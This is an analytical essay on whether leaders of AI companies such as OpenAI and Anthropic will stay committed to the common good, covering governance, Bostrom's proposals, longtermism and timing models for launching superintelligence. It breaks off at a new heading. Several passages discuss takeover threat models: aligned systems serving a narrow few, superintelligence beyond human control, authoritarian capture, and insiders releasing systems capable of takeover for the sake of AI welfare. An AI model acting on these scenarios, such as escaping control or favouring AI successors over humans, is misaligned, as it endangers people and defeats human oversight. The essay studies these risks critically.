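# Whether the leaders of an AI project can be expected to stay committed to the common good

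## The question and the meaning of "the common good"

Several organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that they do so for the benefit of all humanity. Philosophers, lawyers and people in the industry disagree about what this commitment means, whether the people who make it can keep it for decades while the technology makes them rich and powerful, and what others could do if they broke it. The dispute is mainly about the leaders of AI projects, meaning the founders, executives and directors who can decide what a project builds and for whom. An AI project is a company, laboratory or state programme that tries to build the most capable AI systems.

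### The promises and the people behind them

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promises in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary duty is the duty of someone who manages another's affairs to put that person's interests first.) OpenAI still has this mission, and according to its *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now shares it with OpenAI Group, the company that the Foundation controls.

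OpenAI has stated its mission less consistently in its tax filings. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* recounts that the company gave its mission for 2022 as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A form filed in late 2025 dropped both "safely" and the clause about financial return, which Fortune (2026) traced back to the filings for 2016. Fortune also reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, worries that it will be hard to hold the boards of the two bodies accountable for safety now that neither body's mission mentions it. The change is smaller than it looks, though, because the new wording almost exactly matches a sentence in the 2018 Charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the same purpose from the articles of incorporation,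 which contrast it with "the private gain of any person". OpenAI therefore returned to an older formula and gave up the only version of its mission that included "safely".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale, gives its legal purpose as the "responsible development" and upkeep of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither Anthropic's purpose nor OpenAI's includes the word "safety", though "responsible" in Anthropic's covers some of the same ground. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance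 shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

OpenAI's promise to benefit "all" of humanity is about how widely the gains will spread, while Anthropic's promise of "long-term" benefit is about when they will come.

The leaders are few. Eight people sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. They appoint the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and most of them sit on both boards. At Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company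 as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Twice in 2026, a small group decided what a very powerful AI system would be allowed to do, and for whom. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that in April Anthropic introduced its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

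### Superintelligence and alignment

Both promises concern systems more capable than today's. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) assumes that such systems will arrive and examines what would follow. In its scenario, cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth could speed up by several orders of magnitude. Whoever directed the machines would hold an unusual amount of power.

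Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers intend. A system can be perfectly aligned in this sense and still serve a tyrant. Well before today's AI companies existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence's highest goal might be "to serve humanity or some particular human". Engineers who solved the technical problem would still have to choose whether the system served humanity or one person.

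### Four things the promise could mean

The common good is what benefits everyone affected, rather than only the project, its owners or one nation. That excludes a superintelligence that enriches one country at the others' expense. But this definition doesn't settle what "benefits everyone" means, and people who use the phrase have at least four different ideas in mind. To see how these ideas differ, suppose that a project builds a superintelligence, uses it to cure most diseases, gives the cures to everybody, and keeps permanent control of world politics for itself.

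One idea of the common good is the sum of everyone's welfare, with losses subtracted from gains. A project that cured diseases but took permanent control could look good by this measure, since disease hurts billions of people and many of them would give up a vote for a healthy child. But the total depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose another project would have found the same cures *T* years later. The first project then adds only *T* years of better health, worth *g* a year, while its rule causes a loss of *l* a year forever. The total turns negative after *gT*/*l* years. If the yearly health gain is ten times the political loss and the head start is ten years, that takes a century. These numbers are made up, but a permanent yearly loss of any size eventually exceeds a temporary gain, unless later years count for less. If the project governed better than the governments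 it displaced, however, *l* would be negative and the total would keep growing. Adding up welfare therefore gives no reason to object to permanent control as such, because the result depends on how well the project governs.

A stricter idea of the common good requires an outcome that leaves nobody worse off. Economists call a change that helps some people and harms none a Pareto improvement. The case almost certainly fails this test, because somewhere there is a healthy person who cared more about self-government than about medicine. But a free cure that put one clinic out of business without compensating its owner would fail too, so the test rules out nearly every change in advance. Economists also use the idea to compare possible outcomes. Bostrom and his co-authors call an outcome inefficient if some other possible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. By that standard, the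 project's rule is hard to fault once it exists, even if it is a dictatorship, because ending it would make the rulers worse off.

A third reading is based on fairness and holds that each person is owed a share. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of an earlier version of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper, argues that anyone who forces a risk on another person owes that person part of the reward. A project that might cause human extinction puts everyone at risk, so it owes everyone a share. In the invented case, everyone has a share of the medicine, but no outsider has a share of the power. Whether that is fair depends on whether power is one of the goods to be shared, which the argument from risk does not settle.

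In the civic sense, the common good consists of the institutions that people share, such as courts, elections and a free press, and each person's standing to take part in them. An AI project that cures people but leaves them under its control, with no say in how they are governed, fails to serve the common good in this sense, however good its medicine.

OpenAI's leaders have adopted something close to this last reading. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". Free Press Journal notes that in September Altman had named two ways AI could go very badly: humans lose control to AI, or power gathers in one person or company. The invented project is an example of the second. The one-sentence missions of OpenAI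 and Anthropic contain no such limit, so a leader who looked only at those sentences could argue that curing disease had fulfilled them.

A contributor to the *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, expected early access to advanced AI to help dictators hold on to power. The contributor also expected AI-driven medicine to extend life considerably. Death has been one of the main ways power changes hands, so if a project both ruled and cured ageing, its rule would be harder to outlast. That would bring the world closer to lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change some set of values or some group's power.

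The choice between these readings matters in practice because the companies do much of the interpreting. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, say that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. A leader with that leeway could in good faith choose whichever reading was convenient at the time.

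It is also unclear who counts as "everyone affected." Bostrom and his co-authors want a future considerate to beings of all kinds, which would include animals and perhaps artificial minds, whereas both companies speak only of humanity. If people who don't yet exist count too, a project might put very large benefits in the distant future ahead of the welfare of people alive now.

### Bostrom's common good principle

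In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a norm for such projects that he called the common good principle. Under this principle, developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and it should serve ethical ideals that many people share.

The half about benefit specifies who should benefit. On its own, it would permit the project that cures disease and rules the world, at least if we judge by total welfare. The half about ideals rules that project out, since few people think one company should govern the world forever. It also rules out imposing a private theory of the good on everyone out of sincere love for humanity, which may be the more realistic danger with leaders who describe themselves as idealists.

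Bostrom explicitly allowed for profit under the principle, though "only for the benefit of all" sounds like a ban on it. He thought a firm could comply by adopting a windfall clause, under which shareholders keep the profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it goes to humanity at large. He expected this to cost a firm next to nothing, because any given firm was so unlikely to reach the ceiling. The low expected cost makes firms more willing to sign, but it also makes signing weaker proof of commitment, since the clause becomes more expensive as a firm gets closer to success. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, so a ceiling of a trillion dollars in yearly profit would not bind it soon. But investors valued the company at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a founder who signed such a clause today would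 be giving up profits that investors no longer dismiss as fantasy.

The principle also does not require equal shares, a public vote on what to build, or development by a public body, so a single firm could satisfy it. Bostrom offered it as a voluntary moral commitment that might later be written into laws and treaties, and he conceded that its vague wording would eventually have to be turned into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

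The common good principle in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, known as the Asilomar principles, is a later and slightly stricter version. It keeps both halves and adds that the benefit must go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". That wording covers a government that builds superintelligence for its own citizens and a company that builds it for its shareholders. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, repeats the principle but does not supply the verifiable requirements that Bostrom had in mind.

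### The argument of "Alignment to Evil"

*Alignment to Evil* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Tetraspace, gives a short argument with three premises for why the leaders' commitment to the common good matters more in an AI project than in a company that makes aircraft engines.

1. An aligned superintelligence can rearrange the world to hit any narrow target.
2. If an organisation builds one and solves the problem of alignment, its makers pick the target.
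3. Makers without a commitment to the common good will pick what they personally think are good ideas, and "Everyone else will fall by the wayside."

Tetraspace calls a commitment to the common good a "seemingly-necessary" condition for superintelligence to lead to utopia. She defines utopia as a world at least as good as a glorious human civilisation, where people more fully become themselves and far fewer bad things happen for no reason. A world could fall short of that and still be better than the present one. Concluding that the result would be a disaster requires assuming that the makers' aims are bad as well as partial. Tetraspace mentions a finding that a tenth of people claim to want to create a hell of eternal suffering, which is startling if they mean it but is weak evidence about the people who run AI companies.

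The first premise holds only if the AI is enormously capable and successfully aligned. Tetraspace herself expects superintelligence built on the current path to kill everyone, including its makers, in which case the makers' values would make no difference. OpenAI's November essay raises another doubt. According to Free Press Journal's summary, the company thinks even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. If so, there may be no one who can redirect it after its initial aim is set. Still, the rest of the question is worth asking as long as the premise is possible. A flourishing world for everybody is also a "narrow" target, since most ways of arranging matter don't produce one. The danger comes from pursuing an incomplete list of what matters with great precision.

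The second premise, that a few people choose the target, is nearly true on paper. OpenAI has eight directors at the top of its structure, and Anthropic has seven founders and a trust meant to have five trustees. But the power to appoint directors differs from the power to set an AI system's aims. Employees do the training and can object, leave or leak. Investors, customers and courts also influence what a company builds. And if several projects reach superintelligence at about the same time, none of them can rearrange the world unopposed. OpenAI's leaders make a similar point about the present when they write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The premise is therefore strongest when one project gets far ahead, works in secrecy, and needs few people because its AI systems do most of the work. In other situations, it overstates how much the leaders control.

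The third premise is the weakest as it stands. People often produce good outcomes they did not intend. For example, a firm that develops a vaccine for money still saves lives. This happens because customers have something the firm wants and can take their business elsewhere. If machines replaced almost all human labour, as Bostrom and his co-authors imagine, most people would have little left to bargain with, and unintended benefits would become much less dependable. Leaders with largely selfish aims might share anyway because they would give up so little, but that depends on how much they want for themselves.

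Tetraspace contrasts makers who are committed to the common good with makers who pursue what they personally think are good ideas. Yet a committed leader also acts on a personal view of what the common good is. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really think that what they are doing is for the good of humanity. If she is right, leaders can be sincere and still have a narrow view of the common good. A commitment that avoids this has to include some way for other people to correct the leaders, so the argument comes to depend more on the civic notion of the common good and less on the leaders' motives.

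The premises refer to "makers", but the person who picks the AI's target may not have written any of its code. Tetraspace thinks one likely way for a project to lose its commitment is to come under an authoritarian's control. A ruler who understood what superintelligence could do would want control of it, and has soldiers and police to take it. She takes it as obvious that the Chinese government would win any serious disagreement with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Her Western example is a dispute, "brewing" when she wrote, over whether Anthropic may forbid the US military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute has since reached the courts, which have ruled both for and against the company.

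She also thinks halting AI development would not remove the threat. Governments would have to set up the halt and would decide how it ended, so the project that eventually went ahead could belong to the worst of them.

She raises the best objection to this herself. Alignment is a precise technical problem, and rulers who dismiss subordinates for bringing bad news are poorly placed to solve it, so they would end up with extinction instead of the empire they wanted. The historical evidence is mixed. Stalin backed the crank biologist Lysenko, fired geneticists, and failed to raise harvests, but he also hired nuclear physicists and got atomic bombs. An authoritarian who hired people who were both loyal and competent might succeed. People who cared about human survival might even agree to work for him, reasoning that if they refused, someone incompetent would take the job and everyone would die.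 Tetraspace finds no good answer to that reasoning, which shows how the wrong people could gain control of a project even if every employee meant well.

### Three separate questions

Whether the promise is reliable depends on the answers to three questions, and good evidence on one can be useless for answering the others.

The leaders' biographies and present conduct are evidence of whether they are sincerely committed to the common good. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, in a message on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable and promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic's founders have also committed to donate 80% of their wealth. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence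 than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control. Both companies can make such statements easily. The September pause and the restricted release of Mythos Preview are better evidence because each required some sacrifice, though neither tested what the leaders would do with decisive power.

A leader's sincere commitment to the common good today is very little evidence that they will still hold it in 2046. A contributor to a Future of Life Institute discussion of the common good principle thought its main value was in establishing the expectation early, "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". When nobody knew who would win, leaders gave up nothing by agreeing that the prize belonged to everyone. The likely winners are now somewhat clearer. A handful of companies lead, and their founders hold very valuable shares and have more reason than they had ten years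 ago to convince themselves that they deserve a larger part of the prize. People's values can also change without any such motive.

Kreps expects the real test of the leaders' commitment to come when public benefit "becomes costly", which raises the question of whether anyone could then hold them to it. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the phrase was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. A public benefit corporation's purpose does have legal force, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain why that matters. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had judged him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse in such a case.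 But protecting directors who want to keep the promise does not compel the others to keep it, and the directors in office when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen by a new majority or a government.

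## Present welfare and astronomical goods as rival aims

A leader who sincerely wants to benefit humanity still has to decide how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. Present welfare is the wellbeing of people alive now or soon, including their health, income, safety and freedom. Astronomical goods are the value that a very long or very large future could contain, such as vast numbers of good lives beyond Earth. OpenAI's mission mentions neither, and Anthropic's mentions "long-term benefit" without specifying how long. The choice between these aims matters because it can greatly change how fast leaders move a project and how much danger they accept. Bostrom has worked out the consequences of each aim in papers published 23 years apart.

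### Astronomical waste

Stars are already giving off energy, and almost none of it benefits anyone. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) treats every year before civilisation spreads among the stars as a loss, because that energy could have supported people living good lives. Bostrom estimates the loss in four steps.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
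2. With technology that engineers have already outlined, a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so all these computers together could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at once.
4. If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second.

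His lower estimate does not assume that simulated people are possible. It puts ten billion ordinary humans around each star, which makes 10²³ people, and each second of delay would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. If the good future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it and extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that future. He writes that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By existential risk he means a threat that would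 wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Writers often use "astronomical waste", the title of Nick Bostrom's paper, to mean the loss that extinction would cause. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term points out that the paper itself uses it for the smaller loss from delayed technological development.

### Strong longtermism and the objections to it

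The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill turned this kind of reasoning into a general thesis in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), which defends the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* separates their claim about value (far-future effects do most to determine how good an action is) from their claim about what we ought to do.

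*The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) claims that an enormous number of people could exist in the future, that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that their importance does not depend on when they happen. The argument also requires that people today can predictably influence that future. Each of these premises has critics.

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so only those who die are deprived of anything. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can drop the idea that adding lives is good and instead improve the lives of a large population that will exist anyway. That reply is useful to someone designing institutions,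 but it gives no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the unborn. It also faces the non-identity problem, because almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who enjoy the better future are mostly not those who would have lived in the worse one. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks this gives plausible grounds for denying that the value of improving the far future creates a duty to do so.

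Discounting later goods reduces how much delay is worth accepting to lower risk, and by more than Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests. The loss from delay would remain enormous with some discounting, as the paper says. But if value shrinks by a constant 0.1% for each year of waiting, a year's delay loses 0.1% of the whole future, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. Most utilitarians reject discounting a good merely because it comes later, but uncertainty about whether the future will arrive has the same effect. If each century carries about a 20% chance of ending civilisation even after a successful launch of superintelligence, the expected future is roughly 500 years long, and reducing risk by one point today is worth about five years of delay. The ten-million-year figure therefore depends on the danger falling almost to nothing after the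 transition.

Tiny probabilities of huge values can justify almost anything. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Releasing it kills 8,000 people on average. If he instead uses Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, the average toll becomes ten billion. With some of the estimates that include space settlement or simulated minds, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ produces trillions of expected deaths, and taking that seriously would rule out ordinary actions such as crossing a street. Häggström puts the present risk from AI well into double-digit percentages, so the objection applies better to an individual decision by a developer than to AI risk as a whole. No safety team could tell whether a year of its work had reduced the risk by one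 ten-millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of one in a billion.

Such a small effect could also turn out to be harmful. A project that waits a year might prevent a disaster, or it might give its lead to a more reckless competitor. Philosophers call this ignorance about distant effects cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill answer it by looking for persistent states, conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since its effects do not fade. This answer convincingly supports avoiding extinction. It is less helpful to a leader who believes humanity will be safer if his company builds superintelligence first, because that belief depends on guesses about rivals, governments and his own future conduct.

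### Bostrom's timing model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, setting future generations aside. Since about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, an average person has about 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the hoped-for rejuvenation. If superintelligence added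 only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching today with never launching, and a real project could also wait. Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety work reduce the risk while people go on dying. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, *m* the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *n* the yearly death rate after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected life is

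(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best to launch at once.

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year (*r* = 0.223). It is then best to wait 3.2 years, after which the risk is still almost 10%. If the risk started at 5%, with the same rate of progress, people would do best not to wait. Waiting is also pointless when safety work achieves almost nothing, unless the starting risk is so high that never launching is better.

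When Bostrom refines the example so that people care 3% less about each later year, the best wait rises to 3.7 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 1.5 years. People who dislike risking the years they already have should wait longer than people who only want to maximise their average lifespan, though Bostrom finds that this doesn't radically change the results.

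The model's death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A rate of 1 in 40 would kill 200 million of today's eight billion people in the first year, but the actual toll is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom chose 1 in 40 to match the average person's remaining life, but it is too high for the early years because so many people are young. With today's actual death rate of about 0.77%, the best wait in the example is about eight and a half years, and the risk at launch is 3%. The exact answer would be slightly shorter because the people now alive would age during the wait.

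In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time after. Before, researchers can study only weaker systems. After, they can test the real system and use its help with safety work, so he assumes that the risk falls fastest in the first weeks and months. In many of his scenarios, people do best if developers reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured, and leaders would have to pause when they have the most to gain by continuing.

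He also models safety tests, which let a project launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results. He lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, development could move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, and enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state control. He does not claim that his models settle policy.

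### What one year of delay is worth

A simpler calculation shows more clearly how far apart the two aims are. Suppose 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, and superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A project could launch now, or it could spend one more year reducing the chance that the launch kills everyone.

Of the people now alive, 60 million would die during the extra year. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by *d*, it saves *d* × 8 billion lives on average. Waiting therefore saves more lives than it loses if *d* is greater than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.0075 (0.75 of a percentage point). For someone who adds up all future lives, the 2003 figures imply that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth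 of a point, a threshold 7.5 million times smaller.

Both answers assume that a failed launch kills everybody, that a successful one ends the danger, and that during the year no rival launches and nothing else threatens humanity. The table shows how far the risk would have to fall, in percentage points, under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Counting people now alive | Counting all future lives |
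|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 0.0000001 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.375 | 0.0000001 |
| AI gives the dying 10 more years each, and an average person has 40 years to lose | 0.19 | 0.0000001 |
| The good future lasts a million years instead of a billion | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| Each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes, which superintelligence would end | 0.85 | 0.1 |

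The last row changes the comparison most, because a small continuing danger from nuclear war or engineered diseases puts the whole future at risk every year. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore not wait indefinitely, and the gap between the aims shrinks from a factor of millions to less than ten. A rival can change the answer even more, because if a less careful project would launch during the year, waiting could raise the total risk, and neither aim would then favour waiting.

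### Where the aims part

Leaders with either aim would want to avoid extinction, and they would often make the same choice. For example, if another year of work would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, both should wait.

Leaders with these two aims would disagree about when to launch once safety progress slows down. In the earlier example, the risk that launching kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. A leader who counts only the living would wait 3 to 8.5 years, depending on the death rate used, and would launch with a 3% to 10% risk. A leader who adds up all future lives would wait about 79 years if nothing else threatened humanity, and most people alive today would be dead by then. If other causes posed a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity, the wait would be about 17 years. In either case, this leader would launch only once the risk was below 0.5%.

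Selfish leaders would probably be even less patient. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher ones. A leader's age and health affect this calculation, even apart from the leader's other aims.

People alive today also have conflicting interests, which an average over them obscures. An early launch might save someone with a terminal illness, who has little to lose from it. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so she loses almost no safety by waiting another year, while a launch with a 10% risk would be by far the greatest danger she faces. Bostrom accepts that the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure,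 and he points out that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. A leader who says she is hurrying for the sake of the sick may be sincere, but she is putting their interests ahead of other people's, and neither group has agreed to let her decide.

Häggström doubts that individual consent can solve this, because giving everybody a veto would stop nearly every large technological project. He argues instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Pursuing either aim does not give a leader that consent, however carefully the leader calculates the risk.

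Adding up future lives also raises the question of whether people now alive may be sacrificed. On Bostrom's lower estimate, settling space one second sooner creates more than ten trillion lives, which is over a thousand times the number of people on Earth. If only the sum mattered, a leader who could gain that second by letting billions of people die ought to do it, provided that enough people survived to settle space. Bostrom does not recommend this, and he notes that ethical views that mix utilitarian and other elements may support different conclusions.

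Philosophers who believe in rights can block the step from value to duty by denying that we always ought to produce the best outcome. Longtermists who want to take that step often need what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, that ordinary moral constraints become insignificant when enough is at stake. Mogensen sees strong grounds for rejecting it. A leader who agrees with him could still care a great deal about the far future, and might spend heavily on safety while refusing to kill, deceive or subjugate anyone for its sake. Outsiders may therefore learn more from whether a leader accepts the Stakes Principle than from whether the leader claims to be a longtermist.

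The last disagreement is about AI successors. If a superintelligence killed everyone alive today but went on to fill the galaxies with happy artificial minds, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2003 definition, since intelligent life originating on Earth would survive and perhaps flourish. A leader who believed that such successors were certain, and that their lives were worth as much as human ones, would no longer have the long-term reason for caution and would weigh only the losses from delay. Concern for future lives, which had been the reason to wait 79 years, would then be a reason to launch immediately.

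### The critics and the longtermists' replies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarians inside AI companies endanger humanity. If AIs can feel pleasure, and can produce more of it than humans can from the same resources, then maximising total wellbeing means giving the resources to AIs. The essay imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge. Utilitarian employees might see this as making human control permanent, with terrible consequences for AI welfare, and might release systems capable of taking over. The essay calls this an "insider threat" and suggests that once AI can do most of the research, the government could step in to block the influence of such employees.

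The scenario is possible, but there is little evidence that anyone would act this way. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. That is one person's estimate of other people's opinions, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its remedy also has a drawback, because employees who can refuse to cooperate are one of the few checks on whoever controls a project. A government that replaced them with obedient AI systems would choose the target itself, which is close to the authoritarian takeover that Tetraspace fears.

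One longtermist reply is to compromise. The essay describes a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers giving 99.99% of resources to AIs with a great capacity for wellbeing and 0.01% to humans. Even 0.01% of a galaxy would make every human extraordinarily rich. The essay objects that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose would choose the AIs. This objection is fair against someone who relies on the split as a guarantee, but weaker against someone who treats human survival as a fixed condition and maximises only after meeting it.

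Others defend impartiality. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post about the essay, objects that a moral principle isn't false just because people dislike where it leads, since slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartiality too. The essay's alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to whoever is deciding. Another commenter asks whether this would justify favouring one's own sex or race. Eigenism may have merits for families, but it is an odd rule for the leader of an AI project. The leader's closest connections are to colleagues, investors and fellow citizens, and the common good requires giving strangers more weight than Eigenism would.

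In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp agree that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They object less to longtermists than to their calculations, in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any present concern, such as building a hospital or respecting someone's rights. They argue that the probabilities come from polls of experts about unprecedented events, so the mathematics gives a false impression of precision. The method also favours dangers that are easy to model. For example, few longtermists study how human rights abuses could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe.

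In the abstract quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, Greaves and MacAskill claim that their conclusion is robust to different views about population, how to add up benefits to different people, and how to make decisions under uncertainty. A longtermist can also accept the point about democracy and conclude that protecting democratic institutions is an important way to protect the future. Neither reply deals with rights. If respecting rights matters only because it makes extinction less likely, a leader may violate them whenever the leader calculates that it does not. An early version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) attacked this line because it would make the suffering from climate change look unimportant.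 Treating short-run effects as tie-breakers is a dangerous rule of thumb for someone whose company will affect billions of people within a few years.

Müller and Spielkamp add that a focus on distant risks suits companies because it makes them look responsible without threatening their profits. OpenAI's costly pause in September 2026 made this harder to believe. But the pause was a response to what existing models were doing, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would give up revenue because of a more speculative danger.

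Häggström opposes the race to superintelligence without appealing to the interests of future generations. He asks us to imagine a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and AI companies are taking larger risks with far more people's lives and have asked hardly any of them. He sees considerable merit in longtermism but has come to see it as an "impractical detour", because a risk to everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

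He also warns against setting an acceptable level of risk for each launch separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If companies instead took a 2% risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, shows that Häggström's detour is harder to avoid than it looks. When the paper takes a person-affecting stance, counting only people now alive, it reaches conclusions that Häggström finds abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats it as an argument for accelerating AI. He and Bostrom disagree partly about facts, such as how risky a launch would be and how quickly safety work would help, and partly about whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives to give them a chance of living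 for centuries. A critic commenting on the forum version expected people to cite the paper as a general case for speed despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered and had examined it as one part of a more plausible view.

Either aim can therefore be dangerous in a developer's hands. A leader who cares about the living may accept a 10% risk of killing them, while one who cares about the far future may be more patient but also more willing to sacrifice or replace people. The hardest leader to hold to account may be one who switches between the aims. He could cite the 170,000 people who die each day to justify launching, and the trillions not yet born to justify keeping control afterwards. He could do both under the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic. A published limit on the total risk he may impose, with a rule against overriding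 people's rights for the sake of the future, would at least let others see when he switches.

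## What leaders would share if resources were almost unlimited

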